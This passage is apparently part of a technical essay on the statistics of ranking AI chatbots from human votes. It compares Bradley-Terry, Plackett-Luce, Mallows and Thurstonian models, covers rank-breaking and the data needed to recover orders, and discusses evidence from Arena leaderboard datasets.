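Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, which compare every chatbot with the same reference answers, use the second design. It works well if the reference is about as good as the chatbots, but needs about five times as many votes if the reference loses 95% of the time. A leaderboard that seldom compares old systems directly with new ones is closer to the third design, so its comparisons between the two groups may be the least reliable.

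These designs depend on a score model to fill in the missing pairs. Under Bradley-Terry or Case V, a connected set of comparisons is enough to estimate every score. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that this no longer holds if the analyst assumes only strong stochastic transitivity or, as in Mallows-RMJ, the same error rate on every pair. With a fixed error rate, for example, comparisons with a single reference can never rank the chatbots that beat it.

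### What one ranking is worth

Suppose a judge ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. This ranking implies six pairwise results: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. In a ranking, A must beat C if A beats B and B beats C, so the result for A against C adds no information. Six separate votes on these pairs could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those outcomes form a ranking.

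Two pairwise results from the same ranking can be correlated even when neither implies the other. If the four responses are equally good, A beats both B and C in a third of rankings. With separate votes, this would happen only a quarter of the time.

An analyst can fit Plackett-Luce to whole rankings, or split the rankings into pairs and fit Bradley-Terry, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true reward if the rankings follow Plackett-Luce, but that with enough data, splitting gives estimates with larger variance. In their simulations with up to 500 rankings, fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors, and the advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than of four.

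When the responses are equally good, we can calculate how many independent votes, spread evenly over the pairs, would estimate the scores as precisely as one ranking. The table gives these numbers.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Value in votes, fitted whole | Value in votes, split into pairs | Extra rankings needed if split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6% |
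| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 14% |

The proportion of extra judgments needed when rankings are split approaches a third as lists get longer. For lists of the usual length, it is small enough that robustness to near-duplicate responses could be a good reason to split.

Treating the pairs as independent when calculating confidence intervals is a worse mistake. An interval that should contain the true gap 95% of the time would contain it only 87% of the time for rankings of four and 72% of the time for rankings of nine. An analyst can avoid this by resampling whole rankings instead of pairs.

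The analyst's choice of which pairs to keep also matters. Seshadri and colleagues describe a literature on splitting rankings into pairs, known as rank-breaking. Under Plackett-Luce, keeping only the pairs that involve the top choice also gives the right scores, but keeping only neighbours in each ranking does not, however many rankings are collected. For example, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A should beat C 80% of the time, but among rankings where the two are neighbours, A comes first only 73% of the time.

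The table implies that, if Plackett-Luce is true, asking a judge to rank four responses is worthwhile when it takes less than 3.8 times as long as one vote. Shah and colleagues warn that judgments get noisier as the number of options grows, and cite advice from psychology to show people no more than seven. If ranking nine responses makes judges careless, each ranking is worth fewer than 12 votes.

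### Recovering a Mallows order

Under a Mallows model with Kendall distance, the number of full rankings needed to recover the central order grows only logarithmically with the number of items. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) proves that this growth rate is sufficient and that no method can achieve a slower one.

Their argument uses majorities. Each ranking puts any two items in the right order with probability at least 1/(1 + φ), however long the list. The chance that most of the rankings get a given pair wrong therefore falls exponentially as rankings accumulate. A longer list has more pairs that could go wrong, but a few more rankings reduce the risk for each pair enough to make up for this. To recover the whole order with a probability of at least 95%, it is enough to collect

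2 × ((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))² × ln(number of pairs ÷ 0.05) rankings.

| φ | Neighbours in the right order | Rankings for 10 items | Rankings for 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 120 | 210 |
| 0.8 | 55.6% | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| 0.9 | 52.6% | 4,900 | 8,300 |
| 0.95 | 51.3% | 21,000 | 35,000 |

These figures are upper limits, since items far apart in the central order seldom change places. Making the list ten times longer requires less than twice as many rankings, but raising the dispersion φ from 0.5 to 0.9 requires 40 times as many. When people barely agree, as they might about poems, the number of rankings needed depends much more on the dispersion than on the number of items.

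Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the Kemeny order needs the fewest rankings of any method when the Mallows model is true. The Kemeny order can be hard to compute, but the number of rankings needed for the Copeland order also grows logarithmically. Researchers with limited computing power therefore need not collect many more judgments.

First choices alone are a poor way to recover the order. With 20 items and φ = 1/2, the second-worst item comes first about once in 524,000 rankings, so an analyst would need an enormous number of judgments to tell it apart from the worst. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the list. This result assumes that every judge sees all the items. If judges saw smaller sets, they would sometimes have to choose among only weak items.

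Judges can also rank parts of a long list. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) gives matching upper and lower limits on the data required when each pair appears often enough. If each judge ranks five items drawn at random from 100, a given pair appears in one list in 495 on average. The judges would therefore need to rank about 500 times as many short lists for each pair to appear as often as it would in full lists.

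Short lists are also more vulnerable than full rankings to false judgments. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) considers a Mallows model in which a fixed share of the judgments may be false. If each judge orders only a few items, the worst-case error in the estimated distribution of rankings grows with the square root of the number of items, however many judges take part. Full rankings can avoid this growth because false judgments are easier to detect when each judge orders every item.

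### Why the rates are not comparable

The Mallows result counts full rankings, each of which takes a judge more effort than a single vote. It also concerns the order, whereas the results for Bradley-Terry and Case V concern the size of the errors in the scores. The slow growth of the logarithm in the Mallows result therefore does not show that Mallows models need less data.

The assumptions about the gaps between neighbours in the ranking matter even more. A Mallows model separates every pair of neighbours by the same margin, so it rules out near-ties unless φ is close to 1. The same argument about majorities would give a logarithmic rate for Plackett-Luce too if every pair of neighbours had odds of at least 2 to 1.

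Suppose the latent scores are spread evenly over a fixed range. Seshadri and colleagues prove that, under Plackett-Luce, the sum of the squared errors from ℓ full rankings of n items is proportional to n/ℓ, so the typical error in a single score depends on the number of rankings, not the number of items. With ten times as many items, the gaps between adjacent scores are a tenth as large, and recovering the order takes roughly 100 times as many rankings. The Mallows rate doesn't apply here because no Mallows model describes these data.

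A fair comparison of the three models would use the same judgments, the same goal and the same amount of judges' time. On a real leaderboard, the number of votes needed to rank the systems correctly probably depends more on how many are nearly tied than on which model the analyst fits.

### How quickly real rankings settle

No published experiment appears to have compared how quickly Bradley-Terry, Thurstonian and Mallows rankings of AI systems settle as human votes are added. The closest evidence comes from Daynauth and colleagues, who applied four methods to two datasets, the uneven Arena data (244,978 comparisons) and a smaller, balanced set called SLAM (2,858 comparisons).

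They tested Bradley-Terry, Elo, Glicko (a version of Elo that tracks the uncertainty in each rating) and a Markov chain in which imaginary walkers usually move towards the winner of a comparison. They checked whether each method ranked systems A, B and C in that order when a majority preferred A to B and B to C. They also fitted each method to three-quarters of the data and scored its predictions of the number of wins in the rest, with 1 as a perfect score.

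| Method | Triples in order, Arena | Triples in order, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The methods agreed less on Arena than on SLAM, although Arena had 86 times as many comparisons. Rank correlations between the methods ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 on Arena and from 0.89 to 0.99 on SLAM. This suggests that spreading comparisons evenly can matter more than collecting many of them, though the datasets also differ in their systems, prompts and judges.

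Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets, partly because Bradley-Terry had a low prediction score on Arena. That score is surprising, because a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each system's total wins in the data used for fitting and should therefore come close to the totals in a random quarter of the votes. The low score may be due to how they fitted the model or handled ties.

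The results also don't compare the families of models, because Bradley-Terry, Elo and Glicko all use a logistic curve and differ mainly in how they estimate the scores. Elo's rankings stayed unstable even when Daynauth and colleagues used more than 1,000 random orderings of the votes, but that instability comes from updating scores one vote at a time.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on existing Arena data. They would draw random samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 votes, fit each model to each sample, and compare the resulting rankings with one based on separate votes. Bradley-Terry and Case V should need almost the same number of votes for their rankings to stabilize, because their win-probability curves are very similar.

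### The price of extra parameters

If a model can represent the true distribution of judgments, each additional parameter raises the expected log loss on new judgments by about 1/(2N), where N is the number of judgments used for fitting. An extra parameter is worth adding if it captures a real pattern that lowers the loss by more than this.

For ten items, Seshadri and colleagues' contextual model has 80 more free parameters than Plackett-Luce. When they fitted it to 4,000 rankings of sushi, the extra parameters would have added about 0.01 to the log loss per ranking, but a version of the model improved held-out log loss by 0.77. In simulations with n items and ℓ rankings, the sum of the squared errors in the full model's parameters grew roughly as n²/ℓ, compared with n/ℓ for Plackett-Luce. Using short vectors of length r reduced this to about nr/ℓ. For the full model, they could prove only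 a much looser upper bound, n⁷/ℓ, which they think is too pessimistic.

Some parameters are much harder to estimate from judgments than others, so counting parameters can understate how many judgments a model needs. In a Thurstonian model, a system's variance affects pairwise votes only when the two systems differ in quality. If all the systems are equally good, every pair splits evenly whatever the variances are, so no number of pairwise votes can determine the variances. Covariances among closely matched systems are hard to estimate for the same reason, and flexible covariances have already led to overfitting on Chatbot Arena votes.

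Mixtures can need especially many rankings when judges are noisy. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) studies mixtures of Mallows models in which φ is close to 1. The number of rankings needed grows as a power of 1/(1 − φ), and the power depends on the number of types of judge. With one type, halving 1 − φ requires about four times as many rankings.

Two equal types with opposite central orders are harder to detect because their preferences cancel out in every pair. The analyst has to look for weaker patterns across several pairs in the same ranking. If 1 − φ is halved, detecting the two types takes about 16 times as many rankings.
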